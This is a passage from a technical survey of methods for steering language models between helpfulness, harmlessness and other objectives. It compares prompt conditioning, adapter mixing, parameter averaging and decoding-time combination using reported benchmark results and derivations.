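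Even so, the shifting distribution matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered the same span as (5, 5) with a better trade-off at every point. The gain was much larger for humor and helpfulness.

The table compares MAESTRO with other methods on BeaverTails, using Llama 2 7B as the base model. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups. The scores are averages over five random seeds, and the training hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness on one A100.

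| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humor–helpful | Lowest weighted sum, harmless–helpful | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO's front also matched or exceeded that of multi-objective RLHF, whose eleven runs took 101.94 hours. MAESTRO therefore covered the whole range in roughly the time of one of those runs. On summaries, where there was little to trade off, its hypervolume was practically the same as Bone Soups'.

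Lee and colleagues also tested each trained policy on a pair of dimensions it hadn't been trained on. They took a policy trained for harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the text at the start of the prompt, and measured humor and helpfulness, then did the reverse. The policies covered most of the front, with a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO teaches a model to act on stated preferences in general. Reply length could also explain some of this result, because both pairs include helpfulness and the humor score favors short, casual replies. A policy that learned to write less when the helpfulness percentage fell would do well on humor and helpfulness without having learned anything about humor.

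In another test, they scored each method's existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both, probably because it had learned the quirks of the original reward models. The BeaverTails result is more reliable because the HH-RLHF harmlessness model rewarded refusals of harmless questions.

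Prompt conditioning doesn't always work. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 with an adapter, its results stayed similar across all settings, even after four passes through the data. MO-ODPO learns from pairs of responses, so changing the preference weights changes the labels only if the model already writes pairs in which each response is better on a different dimension. Gupta and colleagues had used a larger model, trained all its parameters and trained for longer.

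### LambdaMix: one adapter for each dimension

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, reached a much less favorable result for prompt conditioning. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per dimension and mixes them by the preference weights:

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + c\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,B_tA_t .$$

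Here $B_tA_t$ is the adapter for dimension $t$ and $c$ is a fixed scale. The same $\mathbf{w}$ also weights the rewards. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the model generates responses with the two adapters mixed in those proportions, and the update favors the responses with the highest value of 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × harmlessness. Whenever both weights are positive, both adapters learn from both rewards, so they are trained to work together. With weights of 1 and 0, the harmlessness adapter has no effect on the response and receives no update.

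LambdaMix uses GRPO with eight responses per prompt and, like GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Training used 32,000 responses, the same number as the prompt-conditioned baseline, while five separately trained models used 160,000 in total.

The table shows helpfulness and harmlessness results for four base models at eleven settings, from 0/1 to 1/0. Reversal counts are out of ten steps for each dimension, with helpfulness first.

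| Base model | Hypervolume: LambdaMix / prompt | Helpfulness span: LambdaMix / prompt | Reversals: LambdaMix / prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 / 0.4402 | 3.743 / 0.432 | 0 and 0 / 5 and 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 / 0.7466 | 0.787 / 0.476 | 0 and 3 / 6 and 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 / 0.7760 | 1.931 / 0.300 | 1 and 0 / 3 and 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 / 0.7962 | 1.108 / 0.418 | 1 and 0 / 5 and 1 |

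The differences in span matter more here than those in hypervolume, because the original Qwen3.5-9B, with no adapter and no steering, already has a hypervolume of 0.6850 under Karouzos and Aletras's reference point. On that model, LambdaMix had a harmlessness span of 1.982, against 0.379 for prompt conditioning. MOC, which had ordered its settings perfectly in He and colleagues' tests, had six reversals in helpfulness and four in harmlessness. Its helpfulness span was only 0.19, so many of these are probably noise around a nearly constant score.

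One method, HoE, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B, reaching 0.7844 with a helpfulness span of 6.11. HoE trains separate adapters, then a router that chooses among them and a merged version. It also beat LambdaMix on that model in a second task, where models solved math problems while obeying rules about format, length or wording. However, HoE needs three training stages, and LambdaMix beat it on all three Qwen models in both tasks.

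The math task is useful because a program can check the answers and the rules without a reward model. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the preference weight on correctness from 0 to 1 increased accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the rules from 98% to 75%. Accuracy never fell and compliance never rose as the weight increased. Prompt conditioning changed accuracy by only 7 points.

Even if average scores follow the preference weights, scores on a single prompt may not. In an example from Karouzos and Aletras, a user asks about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explained false scarcity and warned against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained price anchoring, with an ethical caveat. Across these three settings, the helpfulness score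 rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

### What makes LambdaMix steerable

Karouzos and Aletras trained versions of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B in which the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both stayed at 0.5/0.5. They then tested every version with all eleven mixtures.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
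|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Having two adapters is therefore not enough. If only the mixture varies, every mixture learns the same compromise, and varying only the reward weights gives a single mixture conflicting updates that average out.

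The last row also complicates the comparison with prompt conditioning. Two adapters trained only at equal preference weights had a hypervolume of 0.8203, well above the prompt-conditioned model's 0.7760. LambdaMix has 13.2 million adapter parameters and the prompt-conditioned model has 6.6 million, so nearly half of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume may come from its adapters rather than from how it receives the setting. The adapters don't explain its lead in span, because the two trained only at equal weights could hardly be steered.

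Standardizing each reward separately had mixed effects. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised the hypervolume on all four models, for example from 0.8481 to 0.8735 on Qwen3.5-9B. In the math task, it raised the hypervolume on two models and lowered it on two; the largest drop was from 0.7372 to 0.6558, on Qwen3-4B. It also lowered the hypervolume on both models in a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details while preserving the wording. The math and rewriting rewards already lay between 0 and 1, so there was less to gain from a common scale, and standardization can magnify small differences within a group.

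### Why the two papers disagree about prompts

Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO steers a model through its prompt and beats methods that combine parameters. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, however, prompt conditioning hardly steers the model. The two papers don't disagree about parameter conditioning in general, since both found that prompt conditioning had a higher hypervolume than Panacea on helpfulness and harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras tested a prompt-conditioned version of CLP, not MAESTRO, and Lee and colleagues, who published a month earlier, did not test LambdaMix. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

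Lee and colleagues describe each dimension in a sentence in the prompt, and removing these descriptions narrowed their fronts. Karouzos and Aletras end the prompt with a line that lists numbers next to unexplained labels such as "pku_helpfulness". In the rewriting task, they also ask for a "balanced operating point" whatever the numbers are, which may well have weakened the numbers' effect.

**Sampling preference weights.** MAESTRO draws new weights for every prompt. LambdaMix cycles through four starting points (both extremes, equal weights and one random draw) and uses a single setting for each update. It begins near 0.5/0.5 and moves outward, so the two extremes pass 0.99/0.01 within 40 of the 500 updates. This schedule suits LambdaMix because its formula fills in the settings between the extremes. A prompt-conditioned model on the same schedule would train little at intermediate settings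 such as 0.3/0.7. But it would train often at the extremes, and if it learned to tell them apart, it would have a wide span. Poor sampling is therefore a better explanation for reversals at intermediate settings than for a span of only 0.300.

**The amount of training.** Both experiments used roughly 30,000 responses, but Lee and colleagues took one response per prompt and trained on it four times, while Karouzos and Aletras took eight per prompt and used each for one update. Lee and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high and an adapter of rank 64 instead of 8, though Karouzos and Aletras multiply their adapter's output by a larger constant, which offsets part of the difference in learning rate. These differences could matter more for steering by prompt than for LambdaMix. Until a model responds to the numbers in the prompt, its updates at opposite settings largely cancel,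 whereas in LambdaMix those settings change different adapters from the start.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model from 2023, and then used PPO. Karouzos and Aletras used GRPO on models from 2025 and 2026. The age of the base model can't fully explain LambdaMix's advantage, because the advantage was as clear on Olmo 3 as on the Qwen models. But nobody has tested whether MAESTRO works as well on newer models as on Llama 2.

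The wording and the amount of training seem the most likely causes. Lee and colleagues' ablation supports the first, and the cancelling updates are a reason to suspect the second. A fair test would train MAESTRO and LambdaMix on the same base model, with the same reward models and number of adapter parameters, and with a prompt that explains each dimension.

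## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

LambdaMix trains its adapters together because it will later mix them. Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the joint training. A developer makes one copy of a starting model for each reward dimension and fine-tunes each copy on its own reward alone. At inference, the developer averages the copies' parameters $\theta_i$ in proportion to the user's preference weights:

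$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i .$$

If a parameter equals 0.50 in the helpfulness copy and 0.60 in the harmlessness copy, preference weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness give an average of 0.52. Averaging every other parameter the same way produces an ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either copy. Two preference dimensions require two training runs, however many combinations of weights users request.

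### Why averaging can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. Two networks trained from scratch may store the same feature in different parameters, and averaging them then mixes unrelated features. Rame and colleagues rely on starting all their models from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters close together during fine-tuning.

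The property they need is called linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$ and all preference weights, the averaged model must score at least as high as the average of the copies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Suppose the two copies are policies A and C from the first section, which score (8,2) and (2,8) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the first hypothesis, their equal average must score at least 5 on both measures. This is a weak guarantee, since policy B scored 6 on both. Rame and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front, and treat both hypotheses as claims to test.

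The first hypothesis is plausible because the copies are close together. Over a short distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so a network with averaged parameters gives roughly the average of the two networks' outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between the copies. Averaging the outputs did better in an image captioning test, but it requires running both networks.

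### The error when rewards are quadratic

Rame and colleagues also prove results for rewards that fall off quadratically from a single peak, a reasonable approximation when the copies stay close. In the simplest version, each reward falls equally steeply in every direction:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2 .$$

The best parameters for a weighted sum of the rewards are then an average of the copies, with the coefficient on copy $i$ proportional to $w_i\eta_i$ rather than $w_i$. If the second reward is four times as steep as the first, equal preference weights require coefficients of 0.2 on the first copy and 0.8 on the second.

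Real rewards are steeper in some directions than in others, and then the best parameters may not be an average of the copies at all. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2 .$$

The rewards peak at (1, 1) and (3, −1). They are equally steep in the $x$ direction, so with equal preference weights the best $x$ is halfway between the peaks. In the $y$ direction $r_2$ is four times as steep, so the best $y$ is 80% of the way to its peak, and no single averaging coefficient gives both values.

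| Choice of parameters | $(x, y)$ | Weighted sum at 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the copies | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best average of the copies | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

Rame and colleagues bound the gap between the last two rows. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction, and suppose each copy scores $\Delta$ higher on its own reward than the other copy does. At equal preference weights, their bound simplifies to

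$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{4}\Big(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\Big)^2 .$$

The loss is zero if the rewards are equally steep everywhere. It is at most 2.8% of $\Delta$ for $M=2$ and 16.7% for $M=10$, and it never exceeds 25%, however large $M$ gets. The proof assumes that training reaches the peak of each reward and that both rewards curve along the same axes. Nobody knows $M$ for a real language model, so we can use the bound to explain what makes averaging worse but not to predict by how much.

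### The 2023 experiments

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B to write one-sentence summaries, rewarding one for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the source. For a news story about vampire rumors in Malawi, the first copy wrote that vigilante mobs were killing suspected vampires and that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The second wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As the averaged models gave more weight to the second copy, their summaries mostly dropped details one at a time.

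On Rame and colleagues' version of the hypervolume, where lower is better, rewarded soups scored 0.367 on news and multi-objective RLHF scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, rewarded soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 to 1.186. Rewarded soups therefore roughly matched multi-objective RLHF with two training runs instead of a series of them. Averaging the news models still worked when the researchers doubled the length of training.

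These were fairly easy tests. The summaries had at most 32 tokens, and in the chat and question-answering tasks all the reward models scored the general adequacy of an answer, so they were unlikely to conflict. Averaging did worse than multi-objective training on an image task with two rewards for beauty and one for safety, where the safety reward tended to favor low-quality images.

### Personalized Soups

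Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied averaging to preferences that directly oppose each other. They trained six copies of Tulu-7B, a model based on LLaMA, one for each side of three pairs:

- **Expertise:** an answer that an elementary school student can follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field can.
- **Informativeness:** a concise answer, or one with all the background.
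- **Style:** a friendly and funny answer, or an unfriendly one.

Each copy of the model had learned a single preference, so none had been trained on a combination of them. A simulated user chose one preference from each of three opposing pairs, which gives eight possible combinations, and received a model made by averaging the parameters of the three matching copies.

The evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts for each combination. A judge compared two methods' answers on each of the three preferences, and the method that won on more preferences won the comparison. An answer could therefore win by being more concise and friendlier, even if a child could not understand it.

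Jang and colleagues mainly compared the averaged models with a prompt-conditioned policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations of preferences. The averaged models won 53.0% of decided comparisons when GPT-4 judged, but only 43.8% when humans did. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the preference labels for training. The averaged models did beat the original model prompted with a description of the preferences, winning 62.5% of the human judgments.

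Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic. For averaging, they trained two new copies of the model, while they retrained the prompt-conditioned policy on all 16 combinations. The averaged models won 59.1% of the time in comparisons judged only by GPT-4. Jang and colleagues argue that the amount of training grows linearly with the number of preferences for averaging, but exponentially for the prompt-conditioned policy. With ten pairs, there would be 20 copies to train and 1,024 combinations. But a conditioned policy doesn't need a separate run for each combination and may handle some it has never seen, so this comparison overstates how much training averaging saves. Averaging also weakens the effect of each copy, because a user with ten preferences gets only about a tenth of each copy's parameter changes.

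### Bone Soups: averaging models trained on mixtures

Rewarded soups and Personalized Soups train each copy of the model on a single reward, so intermediate settings depend entirely on averaging the copies' parameters. Xie and colleagues instead train every copy on a mixture of rewards. With two dimensions, one copy might learn from preference weights of 0.7/0.3 and the other from 0.3/0.7. In their two-parameter example, the equal average of copies trained at 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 is (2, −0.58). Its weighted sum of rewards is −2.601, almost exactly the best possible.

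The coefficients now have to be calculated from the preference weights rather than set equal to them. For a user at 0.6/0.4, the coefficient $c$ on the 0.7/0.3 copy has to satisfy $0.7c + 0.3(1-c) = 0.6$, so $c = 0.75$. When Xie and colleagues skipped this calculation in a question-answering task, the results were worse than rewarded soups on one of three pairs of dimensions and only slightly better on the other two.

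With this change, Bone Soups has to extrapolate for a user who wants only helpfulness, but rewarded soups has a model trained for that preference. The same equation gives this user coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which are outside the 0-to-1 range that would keep the merged model between the two copies.

On Llama 2 7B, Bone Soups raised the hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness and humor. Lee and colleagues later compared it with rewarded soups and also found that it did better on both pairs. Xie and colleagues moved each merged model a further 10% to 50% away from the starting model, which may account for part of their gain. Choosing the mixture also takes extra work. They tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as the larger preference weight, in runs a fifth of the full length.

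### Preference Vector: adding and subtracting differences

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoid dilution by adding changes instead of averaging models. They train two DPO models for each dimension, one on the usual comparisons and one with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector $\phi_{\text{help}}$, and the same step gives a harmlessness vector. The user's model is

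$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}} .$$

Here the $\eta$ values are strengths, which don't have to sum to one and can be negative. On Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as Liang and colleagues varied the strengths from −1 to 1.

At strengths of 1, the model scored 2.00 on helpfulness and 3.25 on harmlessness, against 1.81 and 5.57 for rewarded soups. It refused 10% of harmless factual questions, compared with 19% for rewarded soups. The training algorithm may explain much of this difference, since the rewarded soups were made from models trained with PPO. When Liang and colleagues built their own vectors with PPO, harmlessness rose to 5.93 and the refusal rate to 70%.

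They also report that the scores fell to 1.45 and 1.27 when they used only the helpful and harmless models' changes from the base model, without subtracting the opposite models' changes. If the helpful and unhelpful models moved equally far from the base model, the full helpfulness vector would be about 1.85 times as long as the helpful model's change alone. A larger strength might therefore have closed part of the gap, so the result doesn't establish that the opposite models' changes contain useful information.

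Vectors can still interfere with each other when they are added together. On a 3-billion-parameter model, adding vectors for honesty and supportive counseling to those for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. All four qualities still scored higher than in the base model. In *MEAV*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2026) use similar vectors to set three response levels in medical, legal and financial domains, and find that the vectors transfer between fine-tuning stages of the same model.

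### Hierarchical Experts: routing among adapters

An averaged model uses the same mixture for every token. HoE, a three-step method that Li, Du and colleagues (2026) present in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, keeps the specialists separate inside one model and varies the mixture as the model generates text.

1. Subtract the base model's parameters from each specialist's and compress the difference into an adapter. Build further adapters for intermediate preferences by merging the differences, with rules that strengthen changes useful to every dimension and suppress conflicting ones.
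2. Train small routers for selected preference weights. At each token, a router uses the model's internal state to calculate how much each adapter contributes.
3. For each user, select the adapters and routers whose preference weights are closest to the requested ones.

In one example, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. With nearly equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, the model suggests "I think you look beautiful without makeup." The helpfulness adapter contributes most to the opening words, and the other two contribute more to the compliment.

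When Li and colleagues added one intermediate adapter to two specialists, the front improved a great deal near that adapter's preference weights, but the gain shrank quickly farther away. Adding a router as well produced a nearly complete front. With five HelpSteer attributes at equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1 and rewarded soups 58.2. But HoE did not always do better at intermediate settings. On HelpSteer2 prompts with helpfulness and harmlessness combined, it scored 0.66 and rewarded soups 0.74. Karouzos and Aletras's results for HoE also depended heavily on the base model.

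### When the copies drift apart

Opposed rewards move the copies further apart, which weakens both the straight-line approximation and the quadratic bound. Rame and colleagues found that averaging had its largest advantage over multi-objective training when the rewards were similar. In their captioning task, they improved the Pareto front by training another model on an equal mixture of the rewards and averaging it with each single-reward model, because the models being averaged were then closer together.

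Training can also change a copy's parameters in ways unrelated to the preference. Liang and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds and compared the directions of the resulting vectors, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The helpfulness vectors had a similarity of 0.999 with DPO but only 0.257 with PPO. The separate changes that made up the PPO vectors were much more similar across seeds, at 0.925 for the helpful models and 0.874 for the unhelpful ones. This suggests that most of what PPO changed was common to both models and had little to do with helpfulness.

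### Covering new settings with existing models

Shorter distances should help most when the developer averages two models trained at neighboring settings. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with MODPO, the extension of DPO that needs a separate model for each setting. They trained adapters for Alpaca-7B at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with the rest of the weight on harmlessness. They then tried to match models trained directly at five new targets, without any further training, in three ways:

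- **Fine selection** uses the nearest of the six models, and the one with the lower helpfulness weight in a tie.
- **Coarse selection** uses the nearest of three models, at 0, 0.5 and 1.
- **Merging** averages the adapters of the two neighbors in the set of six.

The table gives average helpfulness first and average harm second, over 700 test items. A lower harm score means safer answers.

| Target weight on helpfulness | Direct training | Fine selection | Coarse selection | Merging |
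|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.90 / −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 1.41 / 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 2.42 / 5.82 | same model | 3.51 / 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 5.09 / 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 8.48 / 13.20 | 6.81 / 12.42 |
| Average gap from direct training, without 0.5 | – | 1.06 / 2.32 | 2.01 / 2.79 | 1.11 / 1.18 |

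Merging came closest to direct training overall, but neither merging nor selection matched it consistently. The difference from direct training was too small to distinguish from noise in five of ten comparisons for merging, two of ten for fine selection and one of eight for coarse selection. Merging nearly matched direct training at 0.5 but was off by 2.06 points of helpfulness at 0.9.

The directly trained models are an inconsistent standard for comparison. Their helpfulness fell from 4.47 to 3.54 when the weight rose from 0.6 to 0.7, and from 5.80 to 4.75 when it rose from 0.8 to 0.9. These reversals may be chance, since each setting had only one training run. Every merged model scored between its two neighbors, so merging could not reproduce the reversals. The merged models differed most from the directly trained ones in helpfulness at 0.7 and 0.9, where their answers were more helpful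 and slightly more harmful, and a user might well prefer those answers.

The rule for ties also affected the comparison with fine selection. Every target lay exactly halfway between two trained settings, so the rule always made fine selection take the lower one. Taking the upper one would have given average gaps of about 2.1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harm, the latter smaller than merging's. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend direct training when a setting's exact behavior matters.

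### Uneven steps between settings

Equal steps in the averaging coefficient can also change the rewards by unequal amounts. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness models each score 1 on their own quadratic reward and 0 on the other. With a coefficient of $c$ on the harmlessness model, helpfulness is $1-c^2$ and harmlessness is $1-(1-c)^2$. Moving $c$ from 0 to 0.1 raises harmlessness by 0.19 and lowers helpfulness by 0.01, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises harmlessness by 0.09 and lowers helpfulness by 0.11.

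Xie and colleagues measured how much the gaps between neighboring points on the front varied, where a lower number means more even spacing. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soups scored 0.07 and rewarded soups 0.02, although a longer front can also raise this number. Training at mixtures doesn't guarantee even steps either. In Tsoi and Dönmez's six models, harm rose by 4.47 between helpfulness weights of 0 and 0.2, but by 1.44 between 0.8 and 1. A developer who can train a few extra models should put them where the scores change fastest rather than at equal intervals.

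### What averaging costs

Li and colleagues compared computing requirements for three reward dimensions on Llama 2 7B. The hours are measured on four A100 processors, and the last column gives the time to generate a response relative to a single model.

| Method | Training runs | Hours | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five settings | 5 | 210 | 1.0 |
| MODPO, five settings | 5 | 85 | 1.0 |
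| Rewarded soups | 3 | 126 | 1.0 |
| HoE | 3, plus 2 for routers | 132 | 1.23 |
| Mixing output probabilities | 3 | 126 | 3.10 |

If the developer stores adapters, all five methods take up about the same space, between 7.5 and 7.8 billion parameters. If the developer fine-tunes every parameter, rewarded soups requires storing three full models. Merging takes seconds, but a server with many users needs a separate merged model for each setting unless it mixes adapters for each request.

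Li and colleagues call HoE "predominantly training-free", but that is true only if someone has already trained the specialists. Training them accounts for 126 of HoE's 132 hours.

Averaging takes less training time than multi-objective RLHF, but the training algorithm also affects the time. Five MODPO runs took less time than three reinforcement learning runs. On eight H100 processors, Preference Vector's four DPO models took 4 hours to train and rewarded soups took 31. MAESTRO, which trains a single conditioned policy, took about half as long as rewarded soups in Lee and colleagues' tests. The case for averaging is strongest when the specialist models already exist, or when a developer expects to add dimensions and doesn't want to retrain the existing models.

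## Combining models or reward signals during generation

Parameter averaging merges the specialist models before the user asks a question. A developer can also keep the specialists separate, let each one predict the next token, and combine their predictions according to the user's preference weights.

### Multi-Objective Decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a rule for combining the predictions from the formula that DPO also starts from. Suppose each model $\pi_i$ is the best possible policy for its own reward $r_i$, and all the models share a reference model and the same $\beta$. Then

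$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Raising each model's probability to its preference weight and multiplying gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reference model appears only once on the right because the preference weights sum to one. The right side is also the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) therefore needs no reward model or further training once the specialist models are trained.

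Suppose one model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a second model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The preference weights are 0.75 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Raising each model's probability to its weight and multiplying the results gives $0.8^{0.75}\times 0.2^{0.25} = 0.566$ for A and $0.2^{0.75}\times 0.8^{0.25} = 0.283$ for B. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 2/3.

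Multiplying the two models' probabilities favors answers that are reasonably likely under both. The first section scored three answers to the hunting question: the plain list (8,2), the list with legal advice (6,6) and the refusal (2,8). If the reference model assigns them equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the helpfulness model gives the plain list 88% of the time, the list with advice 12% of the time and the refusal almost never. For the harmlessness model, the figures for the plain list and the refusal are swapped. At equal preference weights, the product gives the list with advice 58% of the time, while averaging the two models' probabilities would give it only 12% of the time.

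### Why the rule is approximate for single tokens

The derivation is exact for whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To get the exact probability of a next token, we would have to add up the products for every response that could follow from it:

$$P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i} \times \sum_{\text{endings } z}\;\prod_i \pi_i(z\mid x,y_{\le t})^{w_i}.$$

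The sum over endings is 1 if the models' probabilities for each ending match, and smaller if they differ. Computing it is infeasible for a long response, so MOD leaves it out.

Suppose both models begin an answer with "You" half the time and "Deer" half the time. After "You", they continue identically. After "Deer", the helpfulness model gives the plain list 90% of the time and adds advice 10% of the time, and the harmlessness model does the reverse. At equal weights, MOD chooses each opening half the time because it doesn't account for the models' later disagreement after "Deer". The exact rule weights each opening by the sum over its endings, which is 1 for "You" and $2\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1} = 0.6$ for "Deer", so it would choose "You" 62.5% of the time.

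MOD also picks the token with the highest product every time instead of sampling. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it would write the token whenever the preference weight on the first model is above 0.5, and the rival whenever it is below. A long answer can still change gradually, because different tokens switch at different weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower the quality of the result.

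### When the models don't meet the conditions

If the models were trained with different values of $\beta$, the preference weights no longer match each reward's relative influence. The exponent becomes $\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta_i$, so a harmlessness model trained at 0.05 counts twice as much per unit of weight as a helpfulness model trained at 0.1, and equal weights act like 2/3 on harmlessness and 1/3 on helpfulness. If the models started from different reference models, the product also blends those reference models and is no longer the best policy under a penalty for diverging from any one of them. The models must also share a vocabulary. If one model treats "harmless" as one token and another splits it in two, their token probabilities don't refer to the same choices.

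Real models are never exactly optimal either. Shi and colleagues prove that the combined policy's divergence from the best one is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $C$ limits how far the models are from the reference model and $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability. This guarantee is weak for long responses because errors add up across tokens. An error of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over 200 tokens, which makes the bound at least 20, too loose to rule out much. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether MOD works with ordinary models.

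Shi and colleagues trained three Llama 2 7B models with PPO, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and compared MOD with parameter averaging at ten mixed weightings. They scored the answers with the same reward models used in training. MOD had the higher weighted sum at seven weightings, and averaging had the higher sum at the other three, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. At all ten, MOD scored lower on helpfulness but higher on harmlessness and humor. At equal weights, for example, MOD scored 0.15 on helpfulness, 0.50 on harmlessness and 0.67 on humor, while averaging scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46.

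In other tests, MOD did worse than multi-objective RLHF on harmlessness and humor, and slightly worse than MODPO on safety, but those two methods need a separate model for each preference setting.

MOD is more robust than parameter averaging in one respect, because it uses only the models' outputs. Shi and colleagues reversed the signs of two sets of attention parameters in a model's last two layers. The model multiplies the two sets together, so the signs cancelled and its answers stayed the same, but averaging its parameters with another model's then gave noticeably worse results.

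They also combined three models that don't meet the conditions: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With 0.75 of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45% of coding problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone, and wrote far less toxic text. At nearly equal weights it solved 22%, fewer than any of the three models alone.

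Preference weights in MOD can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4 lowered the average harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. A user who controls the weights could therefore use a safety-trained model to get more dangerous answers, so a developer would have to block such weights. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a 2026 position paper, argues more generally for separating objectives that users may trade off from constraints that they may not.

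### GenARM: a reward model for each dimension

MOD needs a fine-tuned copy of the full model for each dimension. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, leave the main model frozen and guide it with reward models, which can be much smaller. (They are a different group from Xu, Tong and colleagues, who studied conflicting pairs.)

An ordinary reward model scores a finished response, which doesn't help much in choosing the next token. A developer could apply it to the unfinished response, but it wasn't trained to score those. Writing out a continuation for every candidate token is more accurate in principle but slow. With a 7-billion-parameter main model and a reward model of the same size, one method that used continuations of only 20 tokens took 130.5 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.3 seconds for GenARM.

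GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, $q$, and its score for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

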